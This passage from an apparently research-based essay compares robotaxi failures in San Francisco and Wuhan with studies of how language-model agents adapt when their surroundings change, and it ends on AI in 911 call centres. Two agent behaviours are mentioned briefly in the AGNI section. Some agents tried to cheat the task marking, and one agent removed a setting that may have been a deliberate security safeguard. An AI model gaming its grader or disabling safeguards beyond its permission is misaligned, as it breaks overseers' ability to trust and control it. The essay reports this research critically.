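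The timing is less clear. Waymo reported no notable trouble in the first hours, but firefighters encountered the car at the substation soon after 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. Most of the public's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension stopped new rides, but the cars still had to get off the street, and many probably had to cross more junctions without working traffic lights on the way.

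San Francisco's filing says that the large majority of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to the robotaxis, that the city keeps its records to support emergency work and not to evaluate robotaxis, and that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The city did not try to estimate the total harm, and it asked the regulator to concentrate on larger fleets and larger emergencies in future. A Waymo representative had told a conference in January that the company's cars obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, since the cars blocked only three emergency vehicles, although one was an ambulance.

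### How people handled the same streets

Human drivers do not have to log their stops, so there are no comparable figures for them. The best account is an anecdote from a Mission District resident, who told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment when he ordered an Uber to the airport. He said the driver "had to swerve through them to pick me up". The driver was annoyed, but he found a gap and drove through it without asking anyone. A human driver in one of the five stalled cars could have done the same.

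Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Members of the public helped mainly by reporting blocked streets, and 32 of the city's 42 reports came from calls to 311, its non-emergency line. They could do little else about a robotaxi in the way. Even firefighters have to follow a set of steps, according to SFMTA. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

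A driverless car has no driver to improvise, and when it gets stuck it also takes up the time of dispatchers and firefighters, whom the city relies on to improvise. This second effect of loss by absence was less visible in the hypothetical ferry fleet. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained at the March hearing that her responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

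Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, but it also listed erratic driving by others among the reasons its cars stopped. Human drivers may have moved faster than the robotaxis and also had more collisions, but nobody has published a count.

### Why the requests became a backlog

Simple arithmetic explains how the system could cope for hours and then fail quickly. If *n* cars on the road each raise *r* requests a minute, and *k* helpers can each clear *m* requests a minute, the backlog grows whenever the total request rate, *nr*, is greater than the helpers' total capacity, *km*.

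Two of the four values are partly known. Waymo's 829 cars are an upper limit for *n*, since they were not all on the road at once. For *k*, Waymo said in February 2026, when it had 3,000 cars, that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any given time. KQED reported that the company employs 70, but the total workforce must be larger because the service runs around the clock. The number on duty on the night of the blackout may have been different.

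The rate *r* is secret. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on remote assistance, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. The rates in the following example are therefore assumptions, as are the number of helpers free for San Francisco and how fast they work.

Suppose 50 helpers are available for San Francisco and each clears one request a minute. If each of 829 cars asks for help once every two hours, the helpers receive about seven requests a minute, which they can easily handle. If dark junctions make each car ask once every ten minutes, they receive 83 a minute and the backlog at first grows by 33 a minute. The helpers can just keep up when each car asks once every 17 minutes, or 49 requests a minute in total, but they fall behind when each asks once every 16 minutes, or 52 a minute.

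The backlog stops growing eventually, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not make another request. In this example it levels off when 500 cars are still moving, because they make 50 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can clear. The other 329 cars are stopped, each for about six and a half minutes at a time. The streets will be jammed even though most of these cars will get going again without a tow truck, as most did in San Francisco.

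The real queue was probably less orderly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could have nowhere to go even after a helper approved its next move. Smith also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Either problem reduces *m*, the number of requests that a helper can usefully clear, when *r* is highest.

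Each remedy changes one of the four values. Suspending the service reduces *n* as the cars leave the street, and calling in more helpers raises *k*. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company adjusts the number of helpers to demand, but on 20 December it did not do so fast enough. A software change that lets the car cross more dark junctions on its own reduces *r*. If each car in the example requested help every 20 minutes instead of every ten, no lasting backlog would form.

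That last remedy supports the opposing case about AI agents, because human attention was scarce in San Francisco and the cars might have done better with more freedom to act. But the requests were there because a car that goes when it should have waited can hit someone. Human advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote helper.

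### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and traffic and transport officials went out with Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, the police reported that no one had been injured and that they suspected a system failure.

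*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the fullest account from inside a car. The passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue", while the app still showed the trip as under way. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic nearby. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system had responded. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, and the company offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

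Lu improvised sensibly by weighing the danger of staying against the danger of getting out. He couldn't roll the car to the side of the road, as a taxi driver would have done at once. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, so it was partly luck that nobody was hurt.

Baidu had given no public explanation when Wang's article appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the link between the cars and the company's central system had probably failed, because so many stopped at once. He considered the driving software a less likely cause. The terms "system failure" and "network issue" are consistent with his explanation but don't confirm it. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The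 suspension prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to more cities.

If Zhu is right, Wuhan had the fault that experts had first suspected in San Francisco, the failure of a central link. The overload of Waymo's helpers built up over an evening, affected some cars more than others and eased as the helpers worked through the queue. The failure of a central link can stop every car that depends on it within moments, and extra helpers would not fix this if the cars could not receive their instructions. The solution is to design each car to act safely when it is cut off. Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed for this, typically by pulling over if they cannot reach a helper in time. Zhu also thought that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic.

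Stopping is the obvious response for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, since a stationary car seldom kills anyone. But Smith argues that not every stop is good enough, and that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as fully driverless in the industry's classification. His objection is stronger for larger fleets, because a hundred stopped cars can close a ring road, while other drivers can steer around one.

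### Many small failures or one large one

A robotaxi fleet can be more dangerous in a crisis than the same number of human drivers, even if both are equally reliable on average, because many of its cars can fail together, which is called common-mode failure.

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 taxi drivers, each driver has an independent 1% chance of getting stuck in an emergency. In another city, 1,000 robotaxis all depend on one system, which has a 1% chance of failing in an emergency and stopping every car. Both cities average ten stuck cars per emergency, but in the second, all 1,000 cars stop in about one emergency out of 100 and none stop in the rest.

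| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 cars on one system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stuck | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | About 5 to 15 stuck | None stuck |
| Chance that more than 20 get stuck | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 get stuck | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

In 99 emergencies out of 100, the robotaxis do better than human drivers, but in the hundredth, so many get stuck that they cause a second disaster. A city can tow ten cars in an evening, but it doesn't have the trucks or drivers to tow a thousand, and by then the tow trucks may be stuck behind them. The harm therefore probably rises faster than the number of stuck cars. Emergency planners need to account for this risk, which average performance doesn't show.

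Real cities lie between these extremes. Human drivers do not fail independently, because they read the same warnings, take the same roads out of town and get caught in the same jams. Robotaxis in a fleet seldom all fail together. In San Francisco most of the stopped cars drove on by themselves, and even if all 1,593 long stops had been at dark signals, the cars made more than four successful crossings for each one. Their failures clustered because they shared a cautious rule, a pool of helpers and a blackout, but not every car failed. Wuhan came closer to the right-hand column, although there is no public count of how many cars kept going.

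A mixed fleet would reduce the danger. Cars from two companies with different software and separate networks are less likely to stop at the same time, unless both companies rely on the same mobile masts. Having human drivers in some of the cars would also reduce the danger, as long as enough of them were working that day.

### Fewer crashes on ordinary days

The case for accepting this risk rests on strong evidence of Waymo's safety in ordinary traffic. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

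The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the study's reduction in injury crashes as 81%, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The size of the advantage varied from city to city.

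These benefits are large compared with the known harm from the stoppages. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At the rates above, they prevent about 12 injury crashes a week, or more than 600 a year. The Wuhan police reported no injuries, and San Francisco did not attribute any injury or death to the stalled cars in its filing. Even if the 40-minute ambulance delay had caused a death, banning the cars because of it would probably increase injuries on a city's roads.

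The comparison has two weaknesses. Crash statistics count collisions, so they leave out an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. They also come almost entirely from ordinary days, so a common-mode failure could go unnoticed for hundreds of millions of miles until an earthquake exposed it. In its filing, San Francisco cites its history of great fires after earthquakes and says stalled cars could block evacuation routes. The city argues that the risk increases with the number of cars, and 829 is few for a city where most people might one day travel by robotaxi.

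A robotaxi could keep its low crash rate and also become more reliable in a crisis, for example by getting better at clearing a junction. The 600 injury crashes a year therefore support having robotaxis, but they are hardly a reason to leave this problem unfixed.

Crash statistics also cannot show how an evacuation would go without human drivers. Smith points out that in late 2024 an advisory committee of the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency plans for automated transport and an analysis of how a loss of skill or labour would affect evacuations. The department has since disbanded the committee.

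### Whether the fleets learn

When one taxi driver works out how to handle a blackout, other drivers do not automatically learn it, but Waymo can update the software in every car it owns. After the blackout, the company began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests for help. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. At the March hearing, its staff described better training for hotline operators and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

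They would not tell the supervisors the ratio of helpers to cars or how many staff the company had added for surges, and they would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. Dispatchers had already had trouble reaching Waymo in June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre. They made five calls to the company's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Six months later the dispatchers were on hold again, and the mayor again had to contact the company himself.

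On July 4, 2026, fireworks over San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge drew more people than expected, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck. Many people in the area lost mobile service, and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that if 100 cars got stuck at once, there would be too few helpers to free them all at the same time, which was also the problem in December.

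Again, the cars were only part of the trouble. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) cites Uber figures showing that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m. Uber blamed Waymo for blocking a few key roads, but Uber is a competitor and had an interest in blaming it. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who wants the state to consider keeping Waymo off the streets during major events, called the stalled cars one ingredient in a "stew of bad things". Human drivers can be as slow as robotaxis in a jam, but they are less likely to stay in one until the battery is flat, because they can see the charge falling, give up on the trip and turn round.

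Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed the industry to the city, wrote to the state's transport secretary asking for new standards. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes his view that regulating for typical conditions "is no longer enough". The president of the firefighters' union told KQED that robotaxis travel in a line, and if the first one cannot handle a situation, the rest "turn into paperweights". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. That record deserves some weight, because people rarely film robotaxi trips that go smoothly.

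The December fix was for dark traffic lights, and the trouble in July came from crowds, closed roads, flat batteries and perhaps lost connections, so July does not show that the fix failed. Waymo seems to have repaired one weakness while the fleet remained vulnerable to the next unusual situation. A new kind of emergency can also catch out an experienced driver, but he can try something and see whether it works, and the driver beside him may try something else. Koopman had suggested after the blackout that Waymo stage mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials to take part, which could reveal some of these weaknesses before a real emergency does.

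## How language-model agents cope when their surroundings change

Waymo taught its cars to handle a city full of dark traffic lights only after a blackout had stopped them. A more general AI agent might work out what to do during the blackout. The most general agents of 2026 run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such an agent reads its instructions, takes a step with software tools, reads the result and chooses the next step. According to Wachtendorf and Kendra, good improvisation requires, among other things, dropping a habit that has suddenly become obsolete. Several research teams have tested whether agents can do this by changing the agents' surroundings.

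### Breaking an assumption on purpose

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents at a terminal, a text window where a user types commands and reads the computer's output. They studied what happens when an agent is good at a task but one of its assumptions is no longer true. Their September 2026 procedure, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), creates such situations in four steps.

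1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts an ordinary task eight times. The task stays in the test only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads through the attempts and lists what the successful ones took for granted, for example that the agent could save files in a certain folder.
3. It alters the computer so that one of these assumptions is false. The goal and the marking stay the same, and the instructions do not mention the change.
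4. Automatic checks confirm that the old solution now fails, that a revised one works, and that GPT-5.5 can still succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts. They also remove tasks on which an agent tried to cheat the marking.

In one task, the agent had to count the errors and warnings in a set of log files. The computer had been altered to store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw data, identified the encoding and got the right counts. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and reported that there were no errors. A plant operator who sees every gauge drop to zero must similarly choose whether to believe the readings or check the instruments.

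Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each of 345 tasks, in both the original and the altered version. The tasks came from three existing collections, and in all three, every model succeeded less often on the altered versions.

| Success rate, original → altered | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
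| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

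A model's skill at the ordinary task was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 under ordinary conditions but almost 13 points lower when the surroundings changed. An employer who chose an agent by its performance on ordinary tasks could easily pick the one that copes worse with unexpected changes.

The best models still solved about three quarters of the altered Endless Terminals tasks, so they can improvise to some extent. Part of the drop in success comes from the experiment's design, because AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution. An altered task can also be harder even for an agent that knows about the change. When the instructions revealed the change, the models regained 72% of the lost success on average, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the drop had little to do with having to discover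 it. The experiment compares the models only with one another, not with human programmers.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Most agents ran into the change, and many realised that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the problem equally often, in about 80% of runs on Endless Terminals, but GPT-5.5 then revised its plan in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The models that adapted poorly tended to repeat a command that had just failed and gave up sooner.

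Some models did better with more reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting and slightly worse at the highest.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues gave agents unexpected help instead of an obstacle, planting complete solutions where the agents would probably come across them. In two of the three task collections, the solution was a file named "solution" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was a command whose description said it returned the complete solution to the task.

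| Tasks | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (e-mail, calendars and similar chores) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The most extreme result was on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b encountered the description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

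It is unlikely that the agents left such files alone because they looked like a trap or like cheating. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check what the agents wrote after they had seen a solution and not used it. This check turned up no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and mostly the agents never mentioned it. A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it, so this does not completely rule out distrust. But the agents used the solutions more often when they had more time to reason, which would be odd if they were avoiding them deliberately. They also made good use of a solution that the researchers put directly into their instructions.

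When Engländer and colleagues added a dedicated file editor to the basic command line, the agents completed more tasks but made less use of the solutions they saw. The researchers suspect that an agent with a familiar tool applies it at once instead of looking around. If they are right, equipping an agent well for its daily job could make it less able to improvise, as people do, with whatever is at hand.

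Not all of this applies to the best agents. The only model in both experiments, gpt-oss-120b, was among the worst at adapting in the AGNI tests, so a stronger model might have opened the file.

### A puzzle with hidden rules

Terminals usually stay the same while an agent works. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) uses a less stable setting, a puzzle on a square grid. The agent has to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. It sees only the squares around it, some of them incorrectly. Certain squares follow hidden rules and may produce a piece of the key or a hazard. Looking further ahead uses energy.

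The puzzle also changes during play. Hazards spread, and conditions shift every 25 steps. Every 50 steps, the agent jumps to another part of the grid. After 100 steps, its movements fail more often and looking further ahead uses more energy. The models' instructions included a warning that the world might change, but did not explain how.

Each model played 50 games at each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and grid size. A fifth model, Qwen3, won one of its 150 games. The ranking of the four stronger models changed from one size to the next, but chance could explain much of that, because the margin of error for 50 games is up to 14 percentage points either way.

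How the models played is more informative than their success rate. The stronger ones did most of their looking in the first few steps and then mainly moved, although the grid kept changing. Rescuers would make the same mistake if they surveyed a flood once in the morning and never checked the water level again. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not have people play the puzzle, so nobody knows how serious a failure a 50% success rate is.

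### Training agents on surprises

AGNI also reports an attempt to make agents more adaptable by training Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. The training mostly helped with unaltered tasks, where the model's success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9%. On altered tasks it rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%.

The researchers then trained the model again from the start, replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered versions of the other half. This time it solved 29.5% of the altered test tasks and did slightly better on the unaltered ones too. When they also had it label each step as inspecting, diagnosing, revising and so on, it solved 37.9% of the altered tasks.

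These gains are large, and they are evidence that language models can learn to improvise. But the training and test surprises came from the same procedure and collection of tasks. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, training on surprises raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training to make agents use the planted solutions, and none worked. Rehearsal seems to prepare agents best for surprises similar to the ones they rehearsed, a pattern emergency planners will recognise from their own drills.

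### Newer models and open-ended problems

Stronger models have appeared since all three experiments. By November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) were able to test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 in *Humanity's First Exam*. The paper also mentions recent AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without settling it, so there was no known solution to follow.

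The newest models also do well on long practical tasks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. An agent that keeps repeating failed steps is unlikely to manage that.

Agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than six times the score of GPT-5.5, which was the strongest model overall in the AGNI tests. The AGNI figures therefore probably understate what the best agents could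 do by the end of the year.

A high score on the index is only limited evidence that an agent could improvise in a crisis. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The client has already decided what the problem is, whereas people in a disaster often have to work that out themselves.

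Agents can also have unusual ideas that do not help. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, ran agents on ten past machine-learning competitions and rated how far their methods differed from those of human entrants. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5's methods averaged 1.42 for novelty and those of human gold medallists 0.74, yet only 21% of GPT-5's runs would have won a medal. In 87% of the 92 cases examined in which an agent had a very novel approach and a very poor result, it kept refining the approach, typically without any improvement. GPT-5 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and human competitors also become less adventurous as they go on. But these agents persisted with ideas that weren't working even though they received a score after every attempt, and an agent responding to a flood would receive no such scores.

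### Best performance and dependable performance

A mathematician can let an AI system fail a thousand times, because a computer can check each proof and one success is enough. An agent that directs boats or opens floodgates may get only one attempt, with nobody there to separate its good answers from its bad ones, so its reliability matters more than its best performance.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, and each group tests one skill with small changes between questions. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16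 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they got only 86% of whole groups right on average. GPT-6.2 Astra got the most groups right, at 92.4%. The gap was wider for other leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single tries but only 73.7% of groups, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 91.2% of single tries but only 63.0% of groups.

The human volunteers also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, less than the best models, and there is no human figure for 16 answers in a row. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the exam includes only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the exam whether an exhausted dispatcher would be more dependable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

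Small error rates add up, which matters in a crisis because many tasks consist of steps that must all go right. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes in time, it will succeed 74% of the time. An agent's ability to recover, which AGNI measures, can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

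Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions, miscounted objects and had trouble with partly hidden objects, which are common in rubble or smoke. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might follow an outdated habit and give the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed the key condition.

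A second try often did not help. GPT-6.2 Astra would get 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times, so its answers to nearly every question were either all correct or all wrong. Agents in a fleet that ran on this model would probably all fail the same questions, which is the common-mode failure that can stop many robotaxis at once. Different models also shared some weaknesses. On one question about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes, although they rarely failed the other three questions in the group.

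### Whether many agents have many ideas

When many people face the same emergency, they try different things, whereas a thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice. During the boat evacuation of Manhattan, for example, crews chose their own piers and destinations, so when one captain chose badly, the others did not have to do the same.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and reported that the models repeated themselves and one another. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers reportedly fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

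In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) doubt this conclusion. When they repeated the exercise with 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used the image of a river, and the rest included many rarer images. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the 2025 study's comparison. The study judged similarity against answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ, and it included no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same question with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these counted as highly similar. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are a hivemind.

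A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with humans in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 23 models to 390 requests in 13 languages, along with about three human answers to each request. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers and scored each pair for similarity, with 1 for the same content and about 0 for unrelated content.

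| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

People gave the most varied answers, and adding a second model increased variety more than asking the same model again. For automation, the relevant comparison is between one model and several people, because copies of a single model could replace a workforce of different people.

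The evidence is limited because Davey and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers showed that length does not explain the similarity among a single model's answers, but they did not run the same check for pairs of different models. The requests were ordinary chatbot questions rather than emergency decisions, such as where to send a boat.

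In a real disaster, agents in different places would also get different information, so one at the Battery and one on the Hudson might well act differently even if they ran on the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the wording of a request can reliably increase variety, so an emergency manager could ask for ten different plans and choose among them. Similar behaviour is sometimes useful, for instance when every boat has to keep to the same side of a channel. It is most dangerous when all the agents make the same mistake, such as sending everyone to the same bridge.

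### What software tests leave out

A terminal makes improvising easier because it responds within seconds, often with an error message that points to the cause, and the agent can undo many of its mistakes. AGNI also changes only one thing at a time and guarantees that every task has a solution. Singh and colleagues warn that their results do not show that agents can adapt to several changes at once or in very long tasks. Hurricane Katrina brought floods, power cuts and broken communications at the same time, and some of the problems had no good solution.

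The tests also leave out other people. Much improvisation in disasters happens in emergent groups, where strangers have to agree on who does what. The agents in the AGNI, planted-solution and grid experiments worked alone and didn't have to persuade frightened passengers or convince an official to let them through.

An agent may also remove an obstacle that it has no permission to remove. In one AGNI task, a setting prevented a program from looking for new software packages. One agent found the setting and removed it, and the researchers counted this as a successful adaptation. On a real company's computer, someone might have put the setting there to keep out malicious software. Lieutenant Day also got round rules in New York harbour, but he had the authority to decide and a commander to answer to. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles also needs to tell a broken part from a deliberate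 safeguard, and success rates on altered tasks do not measure whether it can.

The results are most relevant to work that operators already do through a screen. An agent running a waterworks' control software could encounter a changed setting or a false reading much like those in the AGNI tasks, and the pumps may stop if it trusts a false zero. The results are much less relevant to an agent on a ferry, which would need the same flexibility but would also have to see well and sense the current.

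## AI systems in emergency operations and call centres

Dispatchers and emergency managers do much of their work by telephone and on screens, so an AI agent can take on parts of it without doing physical work at the scene. Some American cities already use AI to answer calls, and researchers have proposed a team of agents that would help to run a whole disaster response. The effect on improvisation depends on whether such systems replace people or support them while they still do the job and make the decisions, perhaps with better information or fewer interruptions. A system can do both, because an agent that answers routine calls replaces people at that task but may give them more time for emergencies.

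### Calls that AI already answers

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of centres that answer 911, the American emergency number, are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This includes centres that are only considering a system, so fewer than 42% use one every day. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought AI should start with routine work, such as transcribing calls, translating and answering non-emergency lines. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers, though they have an interest in that answer because it concerns their own jobs.

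The 911 centre in Lake County, Indiana, was badly short of staff and gave its non-emergency calls to an AI call-taker named AVA, which handled more than 35,000 of them within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). That count does not measure how often AVA misunderstood a caller or was slow to recognise an emergency. An error rate of 1% would mean more than 350 mishandled calls, most of them probably harmless.

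Other places have made similar plans. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes an agent named Ashley that will answer the Boulder police's non-emergency line to give dispatchers more time for urgent calls. According to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*, the Salt Lake Valley's emergency communications centre planned to introduce an assistant for routine calls on 4 December 2026 and leave 911 calls with its trained dispatchers. All three systems replace people at one task and support them in the rest of the job.

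In a disaster, however, a non-emergency line can receive important reports. During the San Francisco blackout, most of the city's reports of stranded robotaxis came in through 311. A person who takes ten similar calls in an hour may tell a supervisor about them. An AI call-taker could spot the pattern sooner, since it can compare every call at once, but only if someone has designed it to look for patterns and report them.

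New Orleans uses an AI tool on some 911 calls about crashes. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the tool can start only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The tool checks whether the caller is calling about that crash. If so, it can give the caller information or an update. Otherwise, it sends the call to a person. The city's 911 agency had used the tool for about two years when a newspaper headline wrongly suggested that AI would answer 911 calls instead of humans.

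This design suits a small surge, in which dozens of drivers call at once about the same crash. It would help much less in a hurricane, when callers across the city report different emergencies. Because the tool starts only when all human call-takers are busy, a caller near the crash who needs help with something else may still have to wait for one.

One online commenter asked what would happen if AI answered an emergency call from someone who had to ask for help discreetly by pretending to order a pizza. Such a call works because the caller improvises and the call-taker plays along. The New Orleans tool should pass the call to a person because the call isn't about a crash. An agent with a wider role would itself have to recognise that the pizza order was a request for help.

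In Seattle, AI has supported call-takers without answering calls. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) says the fire department used it to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public. EMS1's later story *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo had warned of bias connected with accents, disabilities and race, and that the department had not dealt with the warning before it began using AI on live calls in 2023. Experts wanted the city to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation. Their concern also matters for improvisation, because a dispatcher who relies on a faulty analysis may misjudge the callers who are hardest to understand.

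### Why staffing matters more than the software

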